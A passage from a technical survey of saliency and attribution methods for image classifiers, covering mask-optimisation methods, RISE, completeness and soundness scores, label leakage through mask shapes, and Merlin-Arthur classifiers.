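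Other recent work also treats $v$ as the main choice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the four Shapley properties naturally desirable and notes that one can choose $v$ to suit the application. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) warns that this choice can lead to legitimate or misleading insights, and illustrates it with the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$. With conditional removal, the scores include a term that depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the inputs. At $(2, 1)$ with $\rho = 0.5$, the paper's formulas give 3.75 for $x_1$ and 0.75 for $x_2$. A newer definition of $v$ removes the correlation term and gives 3 and 2. These scores match the model's formula more closely, but they still divide the joint term $x_1 x_2$ equally, so $x_1$ scores 3 even though the model outputs 2 when $x_2$ is set to zero.

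Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is fair when nobody has said what the explanation is for. But given a task, such as finding pixels that preserve the output, one can compare the maps by testing them on it rather than by choosing between axioms.

Another response is to score groups of inputs instead of dividing their joint effects among single inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for group scores. If two pixels add 1 to the output only when both are present, the pair would get a score of 1.

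One can also look for a sufficient set directly. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) checks methods that select a set of features against the Shapley axioms. These methods have counterparts to the symmetry and null-player axioms. The counterpart to symmetry is that if two inputs have the same effects, swapping one for the other in a best set gives another best set. But selection methods don't seem to have counterparts to the summation property or additivity, and the properties they have don't single out one method. With the duplicate pixels A and B, a search for two pixels that preserve the output of 8 could return A and C or B and C, and nothing in the model makes either answer better.

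## Masks optimised to preserve the output

Most mask-based methods search for a small set of pixels that keeps a label's probability high when a fill-in replaces everything else, or a small set whose removal makes the probability drop sharply. Mask scores don't have to add up to the output, so a pixel that isn't needed to preserve the output may score zero. However, the search usually follows gradients through the network, so noise in those gradients can reappear in the mask.

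### Sufficient and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, distinguish two regions a search can look for. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region shows only one seal, including part of its face and whiskers. The classifier labels this region "seal" with over 90% confidence, although they think a person would struggle to recognise it. The destroying region is much larger because it has to include the evidence from every seal.

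Comparing the size of the smallest region that preserves the output with the size of the smallest region whose removal destroys it reveals redundancy that Shapley values don't show. If any one of 1,000 fur pixels is enough for the output, keeping one pixel preserves it, and destroying it requires removing all 1,000. If the output needs all 1,000, preserving it requires keeping all of them, and removing any one destroys it. Each pixel's Shapley value is 0.001 in both cases.

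As with the duplicate pixels earlier, the smallest sufficient region may not be unique.

### The mask objective

A mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. If $b$ is the fill-in, the edited image is

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot b$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. To find a sufficient region for label $a$, one minimises

$$L(m) = -\log p_a(\tilde{x}) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j} + \lambda_2\, \text{TV}(m)$$

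Here $p_a(\tilde{x})$ is the probability of the label on the edited image. The second term is a size penalty, which charges for every pixel kept. The third is the total-variation penalty, which charges for differences between neighbouring mask values:

$$\text{TV}(m) = \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i+1,j})^2$$

Nine kept pixels have a total variation of 36 if they are isolated, but 12 if they form a solid square, because the square has 12 pixel edges on its boundary.

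A search for a destroying region instead minimises the label's probability and adds a penalty for every pixel removed. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) combines this search with the search for a preserving region in one general objective, with a weight for each, and shows that the objective includes several earlier methods as special cases.

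The size penalty counteracts the spreading of credit. Under the summation property, thousands of pixels with slight effects must share part of the total. With a size penalty, a pixel stays in the mask only if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. This interpretation came later. The penalty's designers wanted to find the smallest informative region and objected to diffuse gradient maps, but they did not discuss Shapley values.

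### From the first mask to the final map

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) connects mask search to gradient-times-input. When masked parts of the image are set to zero, the gradient-times-input score is the derivative of the output with respect to a mask value, computed at the mask that keeps the whole image. A mask search makes a small change to the mask based on these derivatives, recomputes them on the edited image, and repeats.

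The two-input network $f$ from earlier shows what repetition adds. At $(2, 1)$ its output is 2, and the gradient-times-input scores are $(0, 2)$. Suppose we minimise $-f + 0.5(m_1 + m_2)$, starting from $(1, 1)$. At first, lowering $m_1$ reduces the penalty without changing the output, so $m_1$ falls. At $m_1 = 0.5$, the edited input is $(1, 1)$, on the border between two linear regions. Below that, lowering $m_1$ reduces the output four times as fast as the penalty. With small enough steps, the mask therefore settles close to $(0.5, 1)$, where the output is still 2, and keeps about half of the first input, which scored zero under gradient-times-input.

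Fong and Vedaldi describe their method as accumulating information over several gradient evaluations. The sequence of edited images can cross many borders, so the result depends on more than the gradient at the original photograph. But each step still uses the gradient at a single image.

For photographs, they mainly search for a destroying region. With GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, their mask is a grid of 28 by 28 values, and the search proceeds as follows:

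1. Start with a disc in the centre of the image, just large enough that blurring it achieves at least 99% of the drop in probability that blurring the whole image would cause.
2. Enlarge the mask eightfold, smooth it, and shift the image by a few pixels at random.
3. Blur the photograph according to the mask, and run the network forwards and backwards to get a derivative for each of the 784 mask values.
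4. Adjust the mask values to reduce the objective, and repeat from step 2 for a total of 300 steps.
5. Subtract the final mask from 1, so that the removed region appears bright.

In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi report that they tried several starting masks and that a disc worked best. Saturation may explain why. In the example where either of a cat's ears is enough, the gradient at the full image is zero, so a search that starts there would remove nothing. Starting with a disc that already covers both ears avoids this problem.

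They also found that searching for destroying regions gave better-looking maps than searching for sufficient ones. Their explanation is that an image always contains some evidence to remove, whereas it is difficult to raise an already low probability without introducing artefacts.

One can check a mask by editing the image. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training photographs for this label contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another saliency method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the label's probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

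Across many images, the boxes needed to reduce the probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% were smallest on average when drawn from their masks. They did less well on an extrinsic test of drawing a box around the labelled object, with an error rate of 43.1% compared with 41.7% for the plain gradient. They had not expected to do well on this test, since a destroying region may cover only part of an object.

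### Why unconstrained masks are noisy

When every pixel's mask value is optimised freely, the mask can change the prediction without removing the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask whose effect on a photograph of a tabby cat is almost invisible, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat.

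The scatter in gradient-times-input maps helps explain why a mask can easily change the output with little visible change to the image. Suppose a logit of 10 is the sum of positive scores that total 55 and negative scores that total −45. Dimming the whole image by 10% lowers the logit by about 1. Dimming only the pixels with positive scores by 10% lowers it by about 5.5, and a person might not notice the change. Similarly, a search for a sufficient region can raise the logit by about 4.5 by dimming only the pixels with negative scores. In both cases, the mask follows the fine-grained pattern of the gradient.

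Fong and Vedaldi use a total-variation penalty, a coarse mask and random shifts of the image to keep the mask from exploiting the network's artefacts. A pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels fails when the image moves. They argue that an explanation should generalise, and that a mask tuned to these artefacts doesn't represent natural changes to an image.

A coarse mask also reduces pixel-level scatter, though this was not the stated reason for using one. The derivative with respect to one coarse value is a weighted sum of the scores of the pixels it controls. If 64 pixels have independent noise, adding their scores multiplies the noise by 8 but any shared signal by 64. The sum also removes real detail, so a coarse mask, like a patch map, cannot mark single scattered pixels.

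The total-variation penalty tends to blur the edges of the mask. If the penalty squares the differences between neighbouring mask values, a row in which the mask drops from 1 to 0 in a single step adds 1 to the penalty, but a drop in ten equal steps adds only 0.1. Fong and Vedaldi cube the differences instead, which reduces the penalty for the gradual drop to 0.01. Dabkowski and Gal argue that masks optimised for single images are blurry and imprecise because they require a large penalty.

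To test whether the constraints work, Fong and Vedaldi turned their masks into simpler black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 images. The label's probability fell quickly whether they filled the shapes with blur, a constant colour or random noise, even though they had used only blur to find the masks. This suggests that the masks mark regions that matter to the network and that their effect is not specific to blur.

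### A fixed area instead of penalties

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) points out that the output, the size of the mask and its irregularity are in different units, so the penalty weights have no natural values. Different weights produce different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the masks.

Their alternative fixes the area $a$ as a fraction of the image, and looks for the best mask of that size:

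$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m) = a}{\text{argmax}}\ f(m \otimes x)$$

where $f$ is the logit, $m \otimes x$ is the image blurred outside the mask, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. They repeat the search for several areas and report the smallest one for which the logit reaches its value on the original image.

To control the area, they sort the mask values and penalise the squared differences from a target list. If half of a four-pixel image should remain, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1), and a mask with sorted values (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 1) gets a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. They give this penalty a very large weight, so that the exact weight has little effect on the result. To keep the mask smooth, they build it from overlapping soft-edged discs centred on a coarse grid. Each search starts from a mask that keeps everything and takes 1,600 steps. They try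 six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, which takes 9,600 steps in total.

Fong and colleagues claim that no smaller mask can produce an equally high output. This holds only for masks in $\mathcal{M}$, and only if the search has found the best one, which gradient steps cannot guarantee. Optimising the logit also brings back an earlier problem, because adding the same function of the image to every logit can change which mask is best, even though it leaves all probabilities unchanged.

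For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the logit never fell as the area kept by the mask increased towards the chosen area. In one example, however, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher logit than keeping all of it, so the mask had raised the output rather than only preserving it.

In the pointing game on VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Fong and colleagues' method scored 88.0% with the network VGG16, compared with 76.3% for the plain gradient. They made each map by adding the masks for four areas and blurring the sum to obtain a highest point.

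### Averages over random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, uses masks but doesn't optimise them. It scores each pixel by the label's average probability over the random masks that keep that pixel:

$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_a(x \odot M) \mid M_u = 1\,\big]$$

To make a mask, RISE switches each cell of a 7-by-7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid with smooth transitions, and crops it at a random position. It multiplies the photograph by the mask, which sets hidden pixels to zero, and records the probability the model gives the class. The saliency map is the average of the masks, weighted by these recorded probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. *Explaining by Removing* notes that the weighted average matches the definition exactly only if one ignores the intermediate mask values that enlarging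 creates.

RISE uses no gradients, so jumps in the gradient cannot make its maps noisy. This is a side effect of Petsiuk and colleagues wanting a method that needs only a network's outputs. They use a coarse grid because masking pixels independently could trigger adversarial effects, and because there are so many possible pixel masks that a good estimate would take far more samples.

RISE still treats redundant pixels much as Shapley values do. In the earlier example, pixels A and B are duplicates that add 6 to the output whether one or both are present, and pixel C adds 2. If each pixel is present half of the time, A and B each score 7 and C scores 6.5. The two highest-scoring pixels are the duplicates, which together give an output of only 6 out of the full 8. A pixel with no effect scores 5.5, the average output, so only differences between RISE scores are informative.

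Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, report that sampling can make its maps noisy, especially when an image contains objects of different sizes, although the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) calls the maps "smooth, noise-free". Neighbouring pixels share most of their mask values, so the errors should appear as blotches rather than grain. A map can therefore look smooth and still contain errors, and a viewer could easily mistake a blotch for an object.

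On ImageNet with ResNet50, RISE scored 0.727 on insertion and 0.108 on deletion, both better than LIME's 0.694 and 0.122. Three runs gave almost the same averages, but averages over the whole validation set don't show how much a single image's map varies between runs.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents a method based on Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output comes from each input. The method chooses masks using quasi-Monte Carlo sequences, which cover the possible masks more evenly than independent random draws. This halves the computing time compared with the previous best methods.

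### Networks trained to produce masks

Dabkowski and Gal train a second network to produce the mask in one pass, which takes less than a hundredth of a second per image. They train it to select a region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the class, and whose removal prevents the classifier from recognising it. The mask has a quarter of the image's resolution in each dimension, so a 224 by 224 image gets a 56 by 56 mask.

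Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to produce masks, partly for speed and partly because searching for a mask separately for each image overfits. The resulting mask reflects the details of that image more than the classifier's general behaviour. A network trained on 250,000 images can't easily tailor an adversarial pattern to each one, although Dabkowski and Gal accept that it could in theory.

For GoogLeNet, Dabkowski and Gal's masks had a localisation error of 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's. Dabkowski and Gal also proposed the saliency metric, which crops the image to the salient region, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. The score is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image area, with shares below 5% counted as 5%, minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the label. Lower is better, and their masks scored 0.318, against 0.451 for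 the plain gradient.

Such a network may learn where objects are instead of what the classifier uses. When Dabkowski and Gal trained their mask network with only correct labels, it ignored the label and marked the most prominent object. They therefore supplied a false label 30% of the time and, in those cases, applied only the size penalty, which is smallest for an empty mask. This makes the mask depend on the label, but it also means that an empty map for "street sign" doesn't prove that the classifier found no evidence for one.

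Phang and colleagues tested which parts of these designs help. Their mask network uses the classifier's internal activations and gets no label, so it produces one mask per image. The best version keeps a region from which the classifier can identify the correct label, and makes the classifier's predictions on the rest of the image as uncertain as possible. Activations from the last two of the classifier's five blocks were enough to produce the mask, even though it has the full resolution of the image. In a ResNet-50, these activations form grids only 14 and 7 cells wide at the standard input size, so much of the mask's information is coarse.

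Their localisation error fell from 36.1% to 33.2% when they continued to train the classifier on masked images and trained the mask network against many versions of that classifier. But they warn that these maps may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier, because the maps show regions that could be useful to any classifier.

### The effect of the fill-in

Dabkowski and Gal warn that filling the removed region with green could suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe", and that blurring removes little evidence from images with few fine details, such as a seashore. During training, they therefore choose at random between a blurred copy of the image and a random colour with added noise, so that the mask network cannot adapt to one kind of fill. They report that this greatly improves the masks.

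Generated content looks more natural, but it requires another trained network. It can also restore what the mask removed, for example by painting fur into a gap surrounded by fur. Phang and colleagues compared two generators, CA-GAN and DFNet, with simpler fill-ins for a fixed classifier. Lower is better in both columns:

| Fill-in | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36.1% | 0.04 |
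| Blur | 36.2% | 0.08 |
| CA-GAN | 39.4% | 0.11 |
| DFNet | 39.6% | −0.03 |

Both generators made localisation worse, but DFNet scored best on the saliency metric. That metric is weak evidence, because a fixed mask that kept the central half of every image scored −0.09, better than all four.

Gupta and colleagues instead fill in pixels from a random training image, so the kept region has to compete with other content. On Imagenette, this raised the insertion score of their masks from 0.65 with grey to 0.74, even though the test itself used grey. This is perhaps because a search with a grey fill-in can settle on faint patterns of partly dimmed pixels, which disappear when the test restores pixels completely. Random images did slightly worse on deletion, scoring 0.50 against 0.46 with grey.

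### Comparing the designs on one network

Gupta and colleagues also ran three of the earlier mask methods on 1,000 Imagenette photographs, using the same ResNet50 for all of them:

| Method | Trains another network | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | no | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | no | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | yes | 0.66 | 0.48 |
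| Phang and colleagues | yes | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Random map | no | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Blob in the centre | no | 0.74 | 0.66 |

All three mask methods beat gradient-times-input on insertion, though Fong and Vedaldi's did so only narrowly. Their method did worse than a random map on deletion, even though it searches for regions whose removal destroys the prediction. This may be due more to the test, which favours scattered pixels, than to the method. The settings may also have contributed, since Fong and Vedaldi chose theirs for a different network and used blur as the fill-in.

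Of the three methods, the two with the highest insertion scores are not intrinsic, because they train additional networks. Those networks may have learned that objects are usually near the centre, and the central blob did almost as well as the method of Phang and colleagues. The methods of Fong and Vedaldi, Petsiuk and colleagues, and Fong and colleagues are intrinsic, because they use only the classifier, the image and a simple fill-in.

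A good insertion score doesn't show that a map helps people. When Fel tested attribution methods with users, the maps were enough to identify biases in simple cases but ineffective in complex ones.

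## Masks that can justify a wrong label, and the test of soundness

One can run a mask search for any label, even one to which the network gives almost no probability. Gupta and colleagues did so on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, for which the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. The mask for "bird" had an insertion score (the label's average probability as the test restores pixels) of about 0.90, and the mask for "frog" scored about 0.71. On a photograph of a ship, the mask for "cat" scored only 0.18. The searches for "frog" and "cat" already used a total-variation penalty, which earlier methods rely on to keep masks from exploiting artefacts.

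All the visible pixels in the "frog" image come from the photograph of the bird, so the search can affect the output only through which pixels it hides. Hiding pixels can raise the probability of "frog" in at least two ways. Hiding the pixels that support "bird" lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for other labels. The boundary between grey and visible pixels can also form shapes that the network responds to, even if nothing in the photograph has those shapes.

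The mask for "bird" shows that certain pixels can produce the label on a grey background. But if the same search can also find pixels that produce "frog", finding a mask for "bird" is only weak evidence of what the network relied on in the full photograph.

### Completeness and soundness

In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Gupta and colleagues apply both ideas to saliency maps. The statement to prove is that the network gives image $x$ the label $a$, and the label's probability $p$ on the full image measures how true the statement is. The map for that label serves as the proof, and its insertion score $g$ measures how convincing the proof is. The two scores are

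$$\alpha(x,a) = \min\left\{\frac{\max(g, \epsilon_1)}{p},\, 1\right\}, \qquad \beta(x,a) = \min\left\{\frac{\max(p, \epsilon_2)}{g},\, 1\right\}$$

where $\alpha$ is completeness and $\beta$ is soundness. A completeness of 0.5 means that the insertion score is half the label's probability. A soundness of 0.5 means that it is twice the probability. (This completeness has nothing to do with the summation property, which many papers call by the same name.)

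The thresholds $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ keep labels with negligible probabilities from dominating the results. With $\epsilon_1 = 0.01$, any label with a probability below 0.01 gets a completeness of 1 regardless of its map. With $\epsilon_2 = 0.001$, the "frog" mask would have a soundness of 0.001 divided by 0.71, or about 0.0014.

Gupta and colleagues find the lowest completeness and the lowest soundness across the labels for each image, then average each of these two values over the images. This requires a map for every label, not only the predicted one, as does the competition for pixels described earlier.

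They illustrate the scores with an ImageNet photograph to which the network gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. They compare two versions of their own method with the mask network of Phang and colleagues:

| Mask | Insertion score, "desk" | Insertion score, "desktop computer" | Lowest completeness | Lowest soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong total-variation penalty | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
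| Weak total-variation penalty | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

(The 0.08 follows from the completeness that they report. Rounding explains why 0.13 divided by 0.15 is not exactly 0.89.)

An ordinary insertion test would favour the weak penalty, which has the highest score for "desk". But its mask for "desktop computer" more than doubles that label's probability. The masks of Phang and colleagues are perfectly sound because they raise neither label above its original probability, but their mask for "desk" recovers only about two-thirds of that label's original probability.

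### The method and its results

The method of Gupta and colleagues searches for a region sufficient for whichever label the user chooses. It minimises the mask objective from the previous section, including the size and total-variation penalties, but fills the removed pixels from random training images and averages the objective's first term over those images. The search takes 2,000 steps and draws ten new images at each step. For photographs, the mask is a 56 by 56 grid, which the method enlarges fourfold in each direction. The method trains no additional network.

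They evaluated it on 1,000 Imagenette photographs, using a ResNet50 and grey as the fill-in for the test:

| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| – without coarse masks | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| – with a tenth of the total-variation penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
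| – with grey fill-in during the search | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The default version has the best combination of scores. Replacing grey with random images during the search improved both scores, possibly because a mask can't rely on the outline of a grey hole if a different image fills the hole at every step.

Coarse masks and the total-variation penalty greatly improved soundness. People had previously justified both by how natural the resulting maps look, an extrinsic reason. Gupta and colleagues give an intrinsic reason, which is that these constraints make it harder to find a mask that justifies a wrong label.

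They describe the cost to completeness as slight. That is true on Imagenette, but not in their test of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Without either constraint, completeness was 0.97 and soundness 0.19. The penalty alone changed these to 0.76 and 0.70, and both constraints together to 0.71 and 0.75. (This test covered only the two most probable labels per image and used a soundness threshold of 0.1, so its results are not comparable with the table.)

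### Why a weak map can look sound

Soundness penalises a map only for raising a label's probability too far, so a map that raises nothing gets a perfect score, just as a logical system that proves nothing is sound. On Imagenette, random scores got 0.69 for soundness, higher than Fong and Vedaldi's method and Gupta and colleagues' method without coarse masks. Gradient-times-input got 0.80, close to the best result, although its top-ranked pixels reproduce the prediction poorly, as measured by insertion scores. A high soundness score is therefore informative only alongside high completeness.

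A method can also return the same mask for every label without lowering its completeness. The mask network of Phang and colleagues does this, computing one mask per image. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method return the correct label's mask for every label, soundness rose sharply and completeness didn't fall. They call this "cheating", though it may be unintentional. The threshold $\epsilon_1$ helps explain why completeness didn't fall. If the network gives one label a probability above 0.99, every other label is below 0.01 and automatically gets a completeness of 1, so only the mask for the predicted label affects the score.

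To detect such methods, they separately measured the lowest completeness among labels other than the predicted one, using images where the runner-up label has a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one mask did badly on it. The measure cannot detect reuse on images where the network is almost certain, because no other label is probable enough to test.

A more basic problem is that a label can have a low probability even when the photograph contains good evidence for it. Suppose a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, with logits of 10 and 7. Ignoring other labels, the softmax gives "elephant" a probability of 0.95 and "zebra" 0.05. A mask that hides the elephant and lowers its logit to 0 raises the probability of "zebra" to 0.999. If this mask has an insertion score of 0.8, its soundness is about 0.06, even though it marks the zebra correctly.

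Gupta and colleagues show photographs containing both an elephant and a zebra, where their method finds a separate mask for each, and present this as a practical benefit. Their soundness score can penalise the same behaviour. They limit the definition of soundness to tasks where each image has one label, and leave images with several labels to future work. But ImageNet photographs often contain objects from more than one class, and the desk and the desktop computer may be such a case. A low soundness score can therefore mean either that the method creates false evidence or that it finds real evidence that the softmax had suppressed.

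The experiments also do not compare the method with any Shapley method. Gupta and colleagues write that their approach avoids the noisiness of earlier ideas, but neither of their scores measures noise. The insertion score uses only a map's ranking of the pixels. Coarse masks and the total-variation penalty do reduce scatter, but the evidence for this is visual.

The scores describe a method's average behaviour, so they don't show whether any individual map is sound. Gupta and colleagues call them a sanity check and warn against using them as proof that a method is safe for high-risk applications. To check a single image, a user could run the mask search for the most probable labels and see whether it also succeeds for the runners-up. This would take less computation than testing all 1,000 ImageNet labels, but it could miss a label such as "frog", whose initial probability was 0.00001.

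### A theorem for linear models

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a total-variation constraint improves soundness in a much simpler setting. Their model adds up $w_i x_i$ over $d$ coordinates and predicts one label if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. A mask sets some coordinates to zero, and it justifies a label if the remaining sum has that label's sign.

Suppose the terms $w_i x_i$ are 2, −1, 2, −1, 2, −1, 2 and −1. The total is 4, so the model predicts the positive label. A search that may keep any four terms can keep the four negative ones, whose sum of −4 justifies the wrong label. But if the four terms must be next to each other, their sum is always 2, which justifies only the correct label. This depends on the order of the terms. If they were 2, 2, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the last four would justify the wrong label.

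The theorem avoids such unlucky orders by shuffling the coordinates at random. It assumes that $w$ and $x$ both have length 1, that none of their coordinates exceeds $10/\sqrt{d}$ in absolute value, and that the total favours the correct label by at least $\gamma$. A total variation of at most 2 means that the mask keeps a single interval of neighbouring coordinates. For any small failure probability $\delta$, the theorem has two parts:

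- Completeness: if the interval length is at least a constant times $\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ some interval of that length justifies the correct label.
- Soundness: if the length is at least a constant times $\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{d}{\delta}$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ no interval of that length justifies the wrong label.

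The proof treats an interval as a random sample. Multiply every term by $d$, and give it a positive sign if it supports the correct label. The results average at least $\gamma$, and none exceeds 100 in absolute value. After the shuffle, an interval of length $L$ contains $L$ of these numbers drawn at random. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the average of the whole, gives

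$$\Pr[\text{the interval fails to support the correct label}] \le e^{-c\gamma^2 L}$$

for some constant $c$. For completeness, it is enough to pick one interval in advance and make this probability smaller than $\delta$. For soundness, every interval must behave. An interval is determined by its two ends, so there are at most $d^2$ of them, and the probability that any of them fails is at most $d^2 e^{-c\gamma^2 L}$. Making this smaller than $\delta$ gives the length in the second part.

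The same argument fails if the mask can keep any set of coordinates, because there are $2^d$ sets and multiplying by $2^d$ makes the bound useless. The benefit therefore comes from restricting the search to fewer masks, not from visual smoothness, since neighbouring coordinates are unrelated after the shuffle. Any other list of about $d^2$ sets of the same size would work equally well, provided the list is fixed before the shuffle.

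The theorem is therefore a limited guide to photographs, which are not shuffled before masking. Evidence for a second label often lies in one place, as with the zebra, so a connected region can justify that label. Coarse masks also reduce the number of masks the search can choose from, which fits the experiments, but that number is still far larger than $d^2$. Even if each cell were only on or off, a 56 by 56 grid would allow $2^{3136}$ masks.

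The constants that the theorem leaves out are also large. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this type, gives $c = 1/20{,}000$. For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates and $\delta = 0.05$, soundness requires intervals of about 300,000 coordinates, twice as many as the photograph has, even if $\gamma$ is 1, its largest possible value. Sharper inequalities or stricter assumptions reduce this number. For example, if no coordinate exceeds $2/\sqrt{d}$ and $\gamma$ is 0.1, about 48,000 coordinates, a third of the photograph, are enough.

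### Labels hidden in the shape of a mask

In the frog example, the search exploits a network that was never trained on masked images. But a network trained on masked images can learn to predict the label from the mask itself.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector sees the whole image and chooses which pixels to keep, and a predictor predicts the label from those pixels alone. When the selector could keep only one pixel of each MNIST digit, the predictor was still right 96.0% of the time. One pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. For example, a pixel in the top row might mean "3".

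Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective encourages such codes. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the objective penalizes each feature kept, then the best solution keeps at most one feature per example.

To detect this, they train a separate network, EVAL-X, on images after removing each feature with probability 0.5. These random masks don't depend on the image, so EVAL-X can't learn the selector's code. When given the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. They also propose REAL-X, a method that trains its predictor on random masks in the same way. REAL-X kept more pixels than L2X, and its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

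A selector can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test might determine whether a heart scan or an X-ray better predicts their risk of dying. A selector can pass the predictor either the scan or the X-ray and leave out the blood test, because the choice already reveals the test's result. On three artificial datasets, each with one such feature, L2X selected that feature for 24% to 62% of the examples, while REAL-X always selected it.

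Tests that retrain a network to evaluate saliency maps, such as ROAR, have the same weakness. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) turned saliency maps of CIFAR-10 images into black-and-white masks that showed only which pixels ranked highest. They then trained a ResNet-18 to predict the label from these masks alone. For maps that combined integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images.

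They analyse the problem using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling in the removed pixels. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third subtracts the information the mask would add to the filled image. If the fill-in is a constant colour, a network can easily detect which pixels are missing, so the third term is close to zero and the mask's information counts in full.

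*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how readily a network learns from the holes. Li and colleagues blacked out 5% of each CIFAR-10 training image, near the edge and in a position that depended on the class, leaving the objects almost entirely visible. A network trained on these images relied on the hole and made little use of the object, so it classified only 32.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 88.7% for a network trained on the originals.

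Rong and colleagues try to make missing pixels hard to see by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share an edge each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. With this fill-in, rankings of eight saliency methods became much more consistent. The correlation between rankings from removing the most important pixels first and those from removing the least important first rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without.

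Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may have caused much of the earlier disagreement. This is plausible for the retrained networks. But a network that was not trained on masked images can't have learned to use the leaked information, so the improvement without retraining may be due more to the filled images looking natural.

Their test, called ROAD, skips retraining and takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD results for three ImageNet classifiers because the shape of the removed region can leak information in insertion and deletion tests. ROAD reduces leakage from the mask for one label, but it doesn't test whether the method can also produce a mask that supports a wrong label.

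### Training against an opponent

In logic, a sound system allows no proof of a false statement. The soundness score of Gupta and colleagues is less strict, because it covers only the masks that the method itself returns. A method can therefore score well because it is bad at finding masks that justify a wrong label, even when such masks exist.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adds an opponent that searches for misleading evidence. It trains a classifier, Arthur, that receives only the part of an image chosen by one of two selectors. Merlin selects parts that should lead Arthur to the correct class, while Morgana selects parts that should lead it to the wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't indicate which of them made the selection, and Arthur can output "Don't know!" instead of a class. Completeness is the probability that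 Arthur outputs the right class when Merlin selects. Soundness is the probability that Arthur doesn't output the wrong class when Morgana selects.

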